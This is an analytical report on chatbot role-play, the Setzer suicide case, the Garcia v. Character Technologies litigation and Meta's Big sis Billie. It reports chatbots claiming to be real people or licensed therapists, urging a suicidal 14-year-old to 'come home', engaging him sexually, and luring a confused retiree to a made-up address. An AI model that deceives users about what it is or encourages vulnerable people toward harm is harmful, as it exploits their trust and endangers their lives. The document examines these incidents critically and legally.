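The company also displayed a notice that read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia's complaint and Barron's account of Sewell's first months on the app both give this wording. Both describe the type as small. Barron places the notice at the bottom of the screen, and Garcia alleges that the company deliberately made it hard to see. Neither says when the notice first appeared, so it was probably, but not certainly, there throughout his ten months on the app.

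Taken literally, the notice establishes a fictional frame only for what the characters say. The user may still mean what he writes.

### Sorting the messages

| Message | Written as | Kind of claim | Evidence that Sewell meant it or took it as sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had been in the training yard | Sewell, as Aegon | World | None |
| His world was cruel and he was meaningless in it | Sewell | World | He told a therapist character, outside the Targaryen story, that nobody loved him |
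| She loved him | Dany | Feeling | He wrote it in his journal as a fact |
| He should be faithful and avoid other women | Dany | Feeling (jealousy), implied by a request | Only inferred |
| She would be lost without him | Dany | Feeling | His journal describes both of them as suffering when apart |
| He should come home | Dany | World, implied by a request | His journal treats her world as a place he could go |

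The mention of a cruel world and the request for loyalty come from one exchange, which Judge Anne Conway's order of May 2025 reproduces from the amended complaint. Sewell's first words in it are "I won't. Just for you, Dany". He seems to be answering a plea not to harm himself, because he soon asks her not to hurt herself either. Then he writes that he will "keep living and trying to get back to you", so at this point he meant to get back to Dany by staying alive.

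Dany replied with a promise and demanded that he promise in return to stay loyal and not "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women". The line would be unremarkable from a jealous queen in a fantasy novel. As a real request to a 14-year-old it would be alarming, because a boy who obeyed it would avoid girls his own age. No published evidence shows that he turned anyone away because of Dany, and Barron writes that he had never had a girlfriend. In the exchange as printed, the model made the demand without his prompting.

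The remark about a cruel world is harder to interpret, because "the world I'm in now" makes sense both for Daenero, a lord separated from his queen, and for a boy who was in trouble at school and had told a therapist character that nobody loved or liked him. Like the tabletop player who confessed her own grief through her character, Sewell seems to have used his part to tell the truth about himself, but he told it to software that had no other information about him and could not have checked on him afterwards.

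### What the characters answered when he spoke of suicide

The replies varied widely. In September 2023 Sewell told a character whose name Barron gives as "Are-you-feeling-okay" that he was thinking of ending his life. The character pleaded with him not to, listed the happy times he might still have, and suggested that he speak to his family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. Sewell wrote, "You really don't understand."

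That winter he told Dany too. According to Barron, when he used words such as "suicide" she tried to dissuade him and said she could never forgive herself if he did it. In one exchange she replied, "Why the hell would you do something like that?" and said she would die if she lost him. Barron compares Sewell's answer to *Romeo and Juliet*. He then said he hated himself and was ashamed of how he looked, explaining, "I-I'm not good enough for you." The typed stammer is a convention of this kind of role-play, in which characters often stutter to show nerves, so he was confessing something that was probably real while still writing in the style of the game.

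The Dany chatbot asked whether he had a plan. Sewell replied that he would commit a crime and be executed, by a method that fits the world of *Game of Thrones* but not Orlando in 2024. Barron suggests that the boy's feelings were coming out through his persona, or that the two were merging. Within minutes the conversation turned sexual again.

Garcia gives a darker account of a conversation in which Dany also asked about a plan. She alleges that Sewell said he was considering something but wasn't sure it would work, and that Dany replied that this was no reason to hold back. Garcia quotes only that one sentence of the reply, which is hard to reconcile with the pleading replies that Barron prints. Both could be accurate, since a model can generate pleas in one message and something terrible in another. Garcia also alleges that the character kept returning to the subject after Sewell raised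 it.

Garcia testified to senators that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said it was not human or told him to talk to a human who could help. A different character did direct him to people and a hotline in September, but none of Dany's published messages do, so Garcia's statement seems right if it refers only to Dany. Dany always discouraged suicide in character. The reasons to live that she gave him depended on her, which gave a 14-year-old who took them seriously one more reason not to lose touch with her.

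Barron noticed that the replies opposed suicide when Sewell wrote about it plainly, but urged him on when he wrote that he was "trying to get to you" or would "see you soon". The model was continuing the conversation based on its wording, and two separated lovers in any romance might write those phrases.

### "Come home"

According to Barron, the talk of coming home began late in 2023. Sewell apologised for taking so long and promised that everything would be all right once they were together. The chatbot replied that he should promise never to leave again, then get there quickly and come home. The demand for loyalty came immediately afterwards in the same reply, so this was evidently the conversation in which he had said he would keep living.

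On 28 February he wrote, "I promise I will come home to you". According to the court order, the reply began "I love you too, Daenero" and asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king".

Several press versions, including Barron's and the Associated Press story published as ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, leave out the name Daenero, the clearest sign that the reply belonged to the story. Within the story, Dany is a queen telling her lover to hurry. Daenero had been travelling for months, and she had often said something similar to him. "Home" is also a natural word for Daenerys to use, since she spends much of the original story trying to return to the land her family lost.

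Sewell's half is much harder to read that way. He was already at home, in his mother's house. He had usually described what his character was doing, but here he described no ship, horse or doorway. He asked what she would think if he could come, rather than writing that he was coming, which sounds more like checking than playing. After his death, it is difficult to read the question as anything but a real statement of intent in the language of the story.

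A friend might not have understood the same two messages at first either, but would probably have known some of the circumstances. Sewell had spoken of suicide more than once, was in serious trouble at school, and had been without his phone for five days. Anyone who knew even part of this would have asked what he meant by home. A truthful answer to his question would have been that there was no such place, that nobody was waiting there, and that he should find his mother, who was in the house.

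The model had only text to work from. When the model generated the reply, that text may have included some of his earlier messages about suicide, but nobody has published how much of a long conversation the software took into account. Even if it included all of them, they were mixed in with hundreds of romantic exchanges, and "come home" had earlier appeared alongside a promise to live.

In Davidson's example, an actor shouts "Fire!" and cannot make the audience believe that the fire is real. He at least has people in front of him, and one of them might smell the smoke.

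### What he thought Dany was

Garcia alleges that Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that Dany was not real. But Kevin Roose reported in an October 2024 New York Times article that Sewell knew Dany was not a person. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law list that article among the press coverage on their case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. Roose wrote after Sewell's death, so he could have learned this only from what Sewell had written or from people who knew him.

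Other evidence supports Roose on this narrow point. Sewell moved between characters, wrote under three names, and paid for a subscription to keep talking. Garcia alleges that he once borrowed her computer for schoolwork and used it to create a new email account so he could open another account on the app. He knew how the app worked. In the published messages, he never asks Dany whether she is real, and she never claims to be. He may have asked in a message that hasn't been released, but a boy who knew she was software had no reason to ask.

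His journal is harder to explain as a game. He wrote, "I have to remember that Dany loves me, and only me", and added that she was waiting for him. An undated entry describes the two of them missing each other so much that both "get really depressed and go crazy". His list of things he was grateful for included his life, not being lonely, and his experiences with her. Dany could not read the journal, so he was not writing it for her benefit. By the grades used in this report, he *said* outside the chat that he took her claims about feeling as sincere.

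Even so, a journal can be written in character. Teenagers write diaries partly for effect, and Walton allows for games of make-believe with only one player. "I have to remember" is also an odd way to record a settled belief, because people say it about things they are in danger of doubting.

### Shifting

Some of the entries used the word "shifting", which online can refer to reality shifting, a practice that became popular on TikTok around 2020. People who practise it choose another world, often one from a book or film, and write a "script" describing who they will be there. They then lie down and try to move their awareness into it, often by repeating a phrase. They report vivid scenes, after which they find themselves back in their bedrooms. Some regard it as intense daydreaming or dreaming, while others insist, without evidence, that the other world exists and that they have been there.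 As its followers usually describe it, the practice does not involve death.

Sewell wrote that he stayed in his room because there he began to "detach from 'reality'"; the quotation marks around "reality" are his. He hoped to "heal soon, and shift soon". He wrote, "I will shift to Westeros today", referring to the continent where most of *Game of Thrones* takes place. His last entry was a single page on which he wrote 29 times, one line under another, that he would shift.

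Barron sees a boy in the middle of a breakdown, and that may be right. The entries also look very much like those of someone following instructions for shifting. Shifters commonly repeat a sentence to convince themselves of something they don't yet believe. Barron's order of events suggests that Sewell wrote the line about shifting "today" on the weekend after he lost his phone. He lived for several more days and was still writing that he *would* shift, which suggests that he had meant something he could try in his bedroom and fail at. But Barron also reports that Sewell wrote about finding the courage to leave this reality, which sounds more dangerous. "Shifting" may have come to mean something different to him over those days, but nobody can now establish whether or when it did.

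This is why the disagreement between Garcia and Roose settles less than it seems to. Mistaking a chatbot for a woman typing is different from believing that a fictional world can be reached. Somebody with the second belief can know that a company's software writes the messages and still think that Dany exists somewhere else, and that the chats are a way of hearing from her until he gets there. Telling him that the app is a computer program would not contradict that. Even David Lewis, who thought that other possible worlds really exist and used them in his theory of truth in fiction, held that nobody can travel between them.

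The journal is better evidence for the second mistake than for the first. An entry that names a day commits its writer to an event that will or won't have happened by that night, like the jar of honey Martin expected on Thursday. But people also write such things in order to believe them, and someone fully convinced would be unlikely to need 29 lines.

It is also uncertain where he got the idea. Tech Justice Law alleges that the system repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions, but Dany does not use the word "shifting" in any of the messages published so far. Sewell had TikTok on his phone, and shifting was well known there long before he met Dany, so he may have brought it to the chat himself. The model would probably have gone along with it. In June 2024 a tester working for Garcia, posing as a 13-year-old, told a character that they didn't want to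 be here any more and wanted to join it in its own reality. The character first replied that this was too dangerous, then agreed.

### The teacher and the therapist

One of Sewell's early characters was a teacher called Mrs. Barnes. The chat began with the premise that he had misbehaved in class, and he asked for a second chance. It soon turned sexual. Mrs. Barnes was a teacher only within the fiction. Sewell knew he had never been in her classroom, and nothing he did outside the chat depended on her having a job. The alleged harm doesn't require any false belief. An adult who wrote such a scene with a 14-year-old could not defend it by pointing out that both of them knew it was invented.

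Garcia names two therapist characters that Sewell used, "Therapist" and "Are You Feeling Lonely", and includes screenshots of one that called itself a licensed practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. By August 2024 it had been used in 27.4 million chats. Garcia believes that Sewell's were among them but does not have the data to prove it.

The chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist was a statement about its identity made outside any fiction, even though it appeared in an app full of fantasy characters, under a notice that everything was made up. The chats had no plot that called for a licence, and Sewell was writing about himself. When he wrote that he would never feel love from another person, the reply was about coping with loneliness, and the licence served only to make that advice seem more trustworthy. No published message shows that he believed in the licence, but he told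 a therapist character about wanting to die at a time when his parents knew nothing of it.

The company knew that people used its characters this way. Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, said on a podcast in August 2023 that users reported "talking to a video game character who is now my new therapist". In August 2024 Garcia's lawyers opened an account as a 13-year-old and asked a character called Mental Health Helper whether it was a real doctor. The character replied that it was a real person and not a bot. This is the plainest answer in the case to a question about whether a character is real, but the lawyers asked it, almost six months after Sewell died.

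### Who could have stepped out of the story

Sewell himself kept the fiction going, skillfully, for months. He also broke out of it at least once, in September, when he told a therapist character what he was thinking of doing. His parents and his real therapist could not step in because they did not know about the story.

The difficulty with indirect language predated Character.AI. Barron spoke to former Google employees who had worked on Meena, a chatbot project that Shazeer and his co-founder Daniel De Freitas led before they left to start the company. They said it was easy to make the software respond well when someone wrote openly about suicide, but hard when the person used hints or metaphors, as depressed people often do. "Suicide was a big, big, big discussion," one of them said. Romal Thoppilan, Meena's head of safety, wrote a memo on how the model should handle such conversations,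 and he went with the founders to Character.AI. These are the recollections of unnamed people about a different product, but they suggest that some of those who built Character.AI understood why a phrase like "come home" might get past its chatbots.

In the August 2024 tests, Character.AI interrupted the scene eight times with a message that a reply had broken its guidelines. Garcia believes the company had tightened its settings the month before, so the filter may have worked differently when Sewell used the app. On the day she filed the suit, the company announced new suicide-prevention resources and a stricter model for users under 18, according to ABC News.

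Meanwhile, Character.AI marketed its product in two different ways. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* notes that the company invited people to "write your own stories" and to role-play, which describes a fictional frame fairly well. But its listing on Google's app store in October 2024 offered characters that "hear you, understand you and remember you". The company, not a character, made that claim to customers, and a lonely teenager had good reason to take it as sincere.

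### The messages nobody has published

Garcia chose the excerpts in the complaint to support a lawsuit. Her account focuses on the replies that made things worse, and most of the ones that discouraged Sewell became public only a year later through Barron, who also selected from a much larger number. Sewell may have edited some of Dany's lines himself, and Garcia recovered only some of his exchanges.

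The largest gap in the public record is at the end of the chats. In September 2025 Garcia testified that Sewell had written other messages in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential "trade secrets". A week earlier the lawyers had quoted one of these messages, addressed to Dany, in their brief as the most significant evidence so far that the chats had caused his death. The quotation is blacked out in the public copy. The lines that newspapers print as his last words may therefore not be his last, and the redacted message might show whether he was still writing as Daenero.

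## Garcia v. Character Technologies: fiction argued in court

Megan Garcia and Character Technologies agreed that Dany was invented. The company argued that the law should protect its characters like any other fiction, while Garcia argued that it had built them to make a child forget they were fictional. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, considered both arguments in May 2025 when she decided whether the suit could go ahead. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided between them.

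### The company's case and the mother's

Character Technologies moved to dismiss the suit on 24 January 2025. According to Maginative's *Character.AI Claims First Amendment Protects AI Chatbot Speech in Teen Suicide Case*, the company's lawyers compared conversations on the app to video games, social media and other interactive media, which the First Amendment already protects as speech. "The medium makes no difference," they wrote in a passage Courthouse News quoted. They cited earlier suits in which families had blamed a suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" or on the game Dungeons & Dragons.

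A free-speech defence usually identifies a speaker, but the company avoided naming one. It argued that the court did not need to decide who was speaking when a character produced a line, because the First Amendment also protects the public's right to receive information and ideas. As AEI explains, the Supreme Court long ago held that freedom of speech includes the right to receive and to read. The argument suits fiction well, since people can value a novel whose author is unknown, or even an authorless story like Walton's three bears. It also let the company defend Dany's lines without taking responsibility for them as the speaker.

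Garcia's lawyers replied that a right to listen requires a human speaker. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that they described the software as a parrot, generating predicted responses without understanding them. They also relied on a 1983 case about a talking cat, in which the appeals court that covers Florida doubted that a cat had free-speech rights. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, the company's lawyers called the precedent "misplaced".

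Garcia's complaint also alleged that many characters "insist that they are real people" when asked. This seems to conflict with the parrot argument, since a parrot cannot insist on anything, but Garcia was accusing the people who had built and sold the characters. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented her, said "the deception is by design".

In the complaint's full sentence, the characters insist that they are real people "(or whatever the character resembles)". The words in parentheses weaken the point, because a dragon character that answers "I'm a dragon" is staying in the story and would mislead few users. A claim to be human is different, because a user who sees only text cannot tell that it is false.

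### What Conway had to assume

Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) on 20 May, and the court filed it the next day. The company, its founders and Google had asked her to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, reads them in the plaintiff's favour and asks whether they make a plausible claim. Conway therefore made no findings about Sewell, and any statement in her order that he believed in Dany is an allegation from his mother's complaint.

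### Why the output was not yet speech

Conway first agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller who challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men, and to a lecturer convicted of giving contraceptives to an unmarried student. Both had been allowed to assert the rights of the people they supplied. She added in a footnote, citing a case about a cat, that the chatbot had no rights of its own.

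The company still had to show that the characters' lines were speech, and Conway thought it had relied too much on analogy. It had compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media. She wrote that the question was how character chat resembled protected media, not whether it did. When the Supreme Court protected video games in 2011, it explained that they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. The company had not given a similar explanation of why words strung together by a language model were speech.

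Conway found more help in a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies moderate posts. If a company writes a program to remove posts that take a particular position, the program carries out a human choice about which messages to exclude. Barrett was less sure that anyone makes an expressive choice when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the model to determine what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She left open whether it was speech, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage".

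Conway's reasoning resembles the philosophers' debate over whether anyone asserts a chatbot's lines, since both depend on whether a person is using the words to say something. Her reasoning fits some parts of a chat better than others. Nobody at the company chose the sentence in which Dany demanded Sewell's loyalty, but a person writes each character's greeting. The user's messages are also human writing, but her ruling did not concern them.

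### A product, but not its ideas

Garcia also sued under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. Judges apply it to cars, water heaters and chairs, but generally not to words or ideas. The defendants said that Character.AI was a service, so this law did not apply.

Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Others were about design. She complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism and did not let users exclude indecent material, and that the company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. One precedent Conway discussed was a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the claim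 concerned a defect in the app and not any idea expressed in it. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects.

This distinction is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to the mannerisms. The app showed an ellipsis next to a character's name, as if someone were typing. The ellipsis belonged to no story and appeared whichever character the user had chosen, so it was clearly part of the design. Garcia also objected that characters stuttered to show nerves. Sewell had typed a stammer himself as a way of writing dialogue. Conway gave no test for deciding whether a stammer from Dany in reply would have been a defect in the app or an expression within it, and the lawyers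 would have needed one at trial.

### Characters that claimed to be people

The fiction mattered most to Garcia's claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. She had to allege a deceptive act that caused actual damage and identify the misleading statements precisely, as in a fraud case. Conway found that she had done so. Garcia had described characters that insisted they were real people, and others labelled as a "Psychologist" or "Therapist" with expertise in named treatments.

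The company argued that the complaint did not show that Sewell himself had been misled. Conway disagreed, citing among other passages the allegation that Sewell lacked the maturity to understand that Dany was not real. She noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed, but she let the claim proceed because Garcia had properly alleged that the company's "anthropomorphic design decisions", its choices to make the software seem human, had harmed him.

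Garcia might have struggled to prove this at trial, because the published messages and Roose's reporting suggest that Sewell knew Dany was software. The therapist's false claim to a licence is much better documented, but the complaint had not linked it to anything Sewell believed. If he instead believed that he could reach Dany's world, a jury would have had to decide whether the company had encouraged that belief and how a trade practices law applied to it.

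### Which claims survived

In Florida a defendant generally has no duty to prevent someone's suicide unless they had taken that person into custody, and Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. Conway instead found a duty because the complaint alleged that the defendants knew the app's risks and, by releasing it, created a foreseeable danger they could control. She also let Garcia argue that the company should have warned parents and that it had unfairly profited from Sewell's subscription and personal data.

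Another surviving claim relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. The defendants said that the complaint described no such simulation. Conway allowed the claim because both sides had offered only bare statements on the point. The fictional frame would not have helped the company much here, since the law covers simulated acts. In quoting one narrated kiss, Conway replaced the chatbot's "you" with Sewell's name in brackets, although the scene called him Jaeden.

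Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She noted that such claims typically require offensive physical contact, and the conduct had occurred through Sewell's phone and other devices. It was also directed at him, not at his mother, who had not been present. Garcia had separately decided to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit.

Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had supplied part of the technology and had knowingly helped the company. One alleged defect was that Sewell read too much meaning into text from characters that had no "accountability for what is said". The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on large language models co-written by Google employees. The idea is close to Searle's account of assertion.

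### When a game was blamed for a suicide

The most useful older case for comparison is *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (Nelson, 1990), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky. Sheila Watters sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons after her son, Johnny Burnett, died by suicide. Players of the game take the parts of characters in an imaginary ancient world, and one of them, the Dungeon Master, narrates the adventure. Watters said that Johnny had become so absorbed in the game that he lost touch with reality.

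In *Watters v. TSR, Inc*, the trial judge, Johnstone (1989), had ruled against Johnny's mother on First Amendment grounds. Nelson reached the same result without deciding the constitutional question, though he mentioned free-speech problems "looming in the background". Under Kentucky law, he wrote, the manufacturer could not be expected to check the mental health of every buyer, and the only sure way to keep the game from fragile players was not to sell it. Nobody had shown that the company knew of any danger, and Johnny's mother had seen none in the years he played. The booklets did not mention suicide and made clear that this was a "let's pretend" game. Nelson added that the law generally treats suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, and that nobody could know whether Johnny would have lived if he had never played.

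Families lost other cases of this kind too. Past Paper Hero's *Waller v. Osbourne*, a summary for law students, describes a 1991 ruling about a recording blamed for a suicide. The plaintiffs could not prove that it contained a hidden message, and the judge held that the audible lyrics were protected speech. In 2002 Boggs, another appeals judge, considered a suit blaming video games, a film and internet material for a 1997 school shooting in Paducah, Kentucky. Conway cited that case for the rule that the ideas in such works are not products. Nelson listed several unsuccessful suits over television, including one about a child hurt while copying a sound-effect trick from a Disney programme.

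### When the fiction answers back

Character.AI has much in common with Dungeons & Dragons. Like the game's players, Sewell chose a name and a family for his character, and he wrote half the dialogue. A story does not become a new kind of thing just because its audience can change it. Nelson's point about causation also applies, since nobody can know how Sewell's life would have gone without Dany.

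The biggest difference is that Character Technologies' own software helped tell the story. The maker of Dungeons & Dragons sold booklets, and the Dungeon Master was another person at the table, usually a friend, who could see a player's face and stop the game if the player said he wanted to die. Character Technologies supplied the equivalent of both the booklets and the Dungeon Master. When Sewell told its characters that he was thinking of suicide, its software wrote the replies. A song about suicide is the same for every listener, but the software wrote its reply to "What if I told you I could come home right now?" for Sewell alone.

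This makes the harm easier to foresee, and Watters had lost largely on that point. Her only evidence that the company knew of a danger was one sentence about what she had later read in newspapers and other publications. By September 2025 Garcia's lawyers had a sworn statement from Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team. Garcia included it with her Senate testimony. Gebru quoted the paper's warning that applications designed to imitate humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". That warning is general and does not mention role-play or suicide. The recollections of the Meena team, who had discussed how their chatbot should answer suicidal users, are closer to what happened to Sewell.

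Nelson also recognised an exception for a jailer or other custodian who fails to protect someone known to be suicidal. Sewell was not in anyone's custody in that sense, but he had stated his intentions in messages that the company's software processed. The publisher of a Dungeons & Dragons booklet receives no such messages from a player reading it. The courts never decided whether the messages meant that the company knew of his intentions, or should have arranged for somebody to know.

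### The critics and the reply

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, thought Conway was wrong to leave the speech question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE's summary of the case, calls her analysis "cursory". When the company asked for permission to appeal immediately, FIRE filed a supporting brief. It argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool, and that higher courts should address the issue before a trial.

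The complaint about Conway's analysis is fair. She quoted the Supreme Court's reasons for protecting video games, and Sewell's romance with Dany had characters, dialogue, a plot and extensive interaction. She criticised the company for not developing the comparison, but she did not test it herself. The argument about tools is harder to apply. It clearly covers a novelist who uses a chatbot to draft a scene. Sewell was also making up a story with the software, so FIRE could argue that the chatbot was his tool. But unlike a pen, the chatbot added lines he had not asked for, including the demand that he avoid other women.

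*Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots*, published by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, raises concerns about other users. It accepts that the families are easy to sympathize with but points out that their complaints give only one side of the story. It repeats the company's warning that the "sweeping" court orders Garcia wanted would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. It also discusses a similar suit that it says Garcia's lawyers filed in Texas on behalf of two other minors. Adults who enjoy harmless role-play would certainly lose something if a court shut the app down, but much less if it ordered the company to pay damages or keep children out of sexual scenes.

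The University of Colorado's technology law clinic, TLPC, supported Garcia, arguing that model output lacks the human intent that makes words speech. It also argued that copyright law denies protection to work that no human made. But copyright gives an owner control over copying, while the company was defending the right to read, and people can have a right to read things that nobody owns. The clinic argued more cautiously that a judge should not decide whether the output is speech without evidence, a position close to Conway's ruling.

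Garcia told senators that if an adult had sent her son the same sexual messages, that adult would be in prison. She asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI. The law punishes fraud and the grooming of children, even though both are often committed entirely in words, so the company might have won the argument that chatbot output is speech and still lost the case.

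### The settlement

After Conway's order, Garcia filed an amended complaint in July 2025. It gave more detail about Google's role and the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Her lawyers questioned both founders under oath. The parties had until May 2026 to finish gathering evidence but settled in January 2026.

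The settlement left the main questions about the fiction undecided. No jury considered whether Sewell took Dany's words as sincere, whether the small notice on his screen was enough, or whether the chats caused his death. No appeals court ruled on whether the characters' lines are speech. Conway's "not prepared to hold" remains the fullest judicial answer in the case, and other courts are free to disagree with it. The settlement also removed the most obvious chance for the public to learn what Sewell wrote in his last, blacked-out message.

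### Kentucky and the bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general brought a separate suit against the company in January 2026. The complaint alleges that Character.AI, which had more than 20 million monthly users, encourages suicide and exposes minors to sexual content. It quotes the company's marketing line, "Characters are good at pretending to be real", which both sides could use. In Searle's terms, someone who announces a pretence beforehand is playing a game like charades, not deceiving anyone. Even so, a company that advertises how convincing its characters are should expect that some customers will be convinced.

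In October 2026 the state released passages that had been blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) summarises several conversations from 2025, after Garcia had sued, in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. The circumstances are unclear, so some of these may have been scenes in a story. The state says that some of the users were children but doesn't give their ages. An email from March 2025 is easier to interpret, because the user was writing to the company's help centre rather than to a character. The user reported that a character had mocked someone's mental illness and urged suicide, so by then the company had at least one plain report from outside the fiction.

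Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour, and reports that the company has since restricted open-ended chat for minors and introduced tools for users in crisis. The restriction goes further than a notice because it limits minors' access to the chatbot instead of only telling them that the conversation is fiction. It also shows that Character Technologies could keep its product on sale while withholding the riskiest part from minors, an option Nelson did not think the makers of a parlour game had.

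On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and would seek a buyer through a court-supervised sale. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The article dates Garcia's settlement to 2025, not January 2026. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue a suit meant to protect the public, though it may struggle to collect any money it wins. The assets for sale presumably include users' stored conversations, some of which Character Technologies had claimed as trade secrets when Garcia asked to read her son's last messages.

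## The New Jersey case: Meta's Big sis Billie, 2025

Thongbue Wongbandue, whom his friends called Bue, talked to Big sis Billie on Facebook Messenger, where he already wrote to his family and friends. It is unclear how he came across the chatbot there. Sewell Setzer, by contrast, had picked his character from a catalogue of invented people, and Pierre had used an app made for chatting with bots. Bue died in March 2025 after an accidental fall while hurrying to catch a train to New York, where he expected to find Billie at home.

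*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, made the case public on 14 August 2025. Bue's wife, Linda, and his daughter, Julie, gave interviews, and the family shared transcripts of the chats. There is no public sign that they have sued Meta, so the record contains no complaint, sworn statement or judge's order like those in Garcia's suit. It is better than the records of the other two cases in that Horwitz could describe the whole conversation, including what was missing from it. Bue and the chatbot wrote about a thousand words in all, of which Horwitz quoted only about 150.

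### The trip

Bue had arrived from Thailand speaking no English, and washed dishes to pay for a degree in electrical engineering. He kept working in kitchens, cooking at the former Four Seasons Restaurant in New York and later supervising in a hotel kitchen in New Jersey. On his 68th birthday, in 2017, he had a stroke. He recovered physically, but his family says he never regained the focus to work as a chef or even to cook at home. Apart from his wife and children, Facebook became his main social outlet, and he often stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood in Piscataway. Linda booked a dementia screening, but the earliest available appointment was three months away.

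On the morning of 25 March he began packing to visit a friend in New York. He hadn't lived there for decades and would not say who the friend was. Linda suspected that somebody was luring him into the city to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to talk him out of it, asked him to help with an errand to the hardware store, got him chatting with neighbours, and hid his phone. In the early evening his son called the police. The officers said they could not stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to put a tracking device in his jacket pocket. At 8:45 p.m. he jogged off towards the station with a roller bag.

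His family watched the tracker move for about two miles and stop by a car park at Rutgers University. Bue had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he wasn't breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse but later confirmed that he was brain dead. The family decided to take him off life support, and doctors pronounced him dead on 28 March.

The day after the fall, the family searched his phone for the friend in New York. They found no clue in his calls and texts, but at the top of his Messenger inbox, above his chats with relatives and Thai friends, were messages from what appeared to be an attractive young woman. Linda asked, "It's a what?" when Julie told her the woman was an AI.

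### The messages in order

Bue's first message was the letter "T", probably typed by accident. Billie's conversations opened with a fixed greeting, "Hey! I'm Billie, your older sister and confidante", and an offer to help with any problem. Julie said every message after the "T" was "incredibly flirty".

Bue called Billie his sister. He invited her to visit him in the United States and promised her "a wonderful time that you will never forget". He seems to have pictured her abroad, like the friends he wrote to at night. Thai speakers commonly address friends and acquaintances with words for an older or younger sibling, so "sister" does not necessarily mean he took her for a relative or was playing along with the greeting. Billie replied that he was making her blush and asked whether this was a "sisterly sleepover" or "something more". An English speaker might hear an innuendo in "a wonderful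 time", but Bue probably meant hospitality.

In often garbled messages, Bue wrote that he had had a stroke, was confused and liked her, and that he was not going to die before he met her. The chatbot replied by confessing feelings "beyond just sisterly love". Bue tried to slow things down, writing "Well let wait and see" and saying they should meet first.

In its next reply, the chatbot proposed that Billie come to New Jersey that weekend. Bue suggested visiting her instead. The chatbot replied that she was only 20 minutes away by car, just across the river, and could leave her apartment door unlocked. Piscataway is about thirty miles from Manhattan, too far to drive in 20 minutes. Bue had lived in New York for years and might once have noticed the mistake.

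He asked whether she was kidding him, wrote that he was going to have a heart attack, and then asked repeatedly whether she was "real". The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" He asked where she lived only after this reply. It gave him the address 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York, with the door code BILLIE4U, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

The address should have looked odd, because sample forms often use "123 Main Street" and 404 is the code a web server returns for a missing page. A language model asked for an address it does not have tends to produce a typical one, so this was probably not a joke at his expense.

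In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Hendrix (2025) read out the chatbot's claim to be real and the address it gave as if they were one message, leaving out Bue's request in between. Bue wanted reassurance that the chatbot was real before he wanted the address, which suggests that the reassurance mattered to him.

| Message | Kind of claim | Evidence that Bue took it as sincere |
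|---|---|---|
| She was his older sister | Identity | Only inferred, from his calling her his sister |
| She felt more than sisterly love | Feeling | He said so, though only to her and indirectly, by asking to meet first |
| She lived a short drive away | World | He acted on it |
| She was real | Identity | He acted on it |
| She would be at the address she gave | World | He acted on it |

His actions are hard to explain unless he believed that a woman called Billie existed and would be at the address when he got there. He packed a bag and held out for a whole day against his wife, his daughter, his son and the police. He could have told any of them that it was only a game, but he said he was visiting a friend. Then he jogged through the dark to catch a train.

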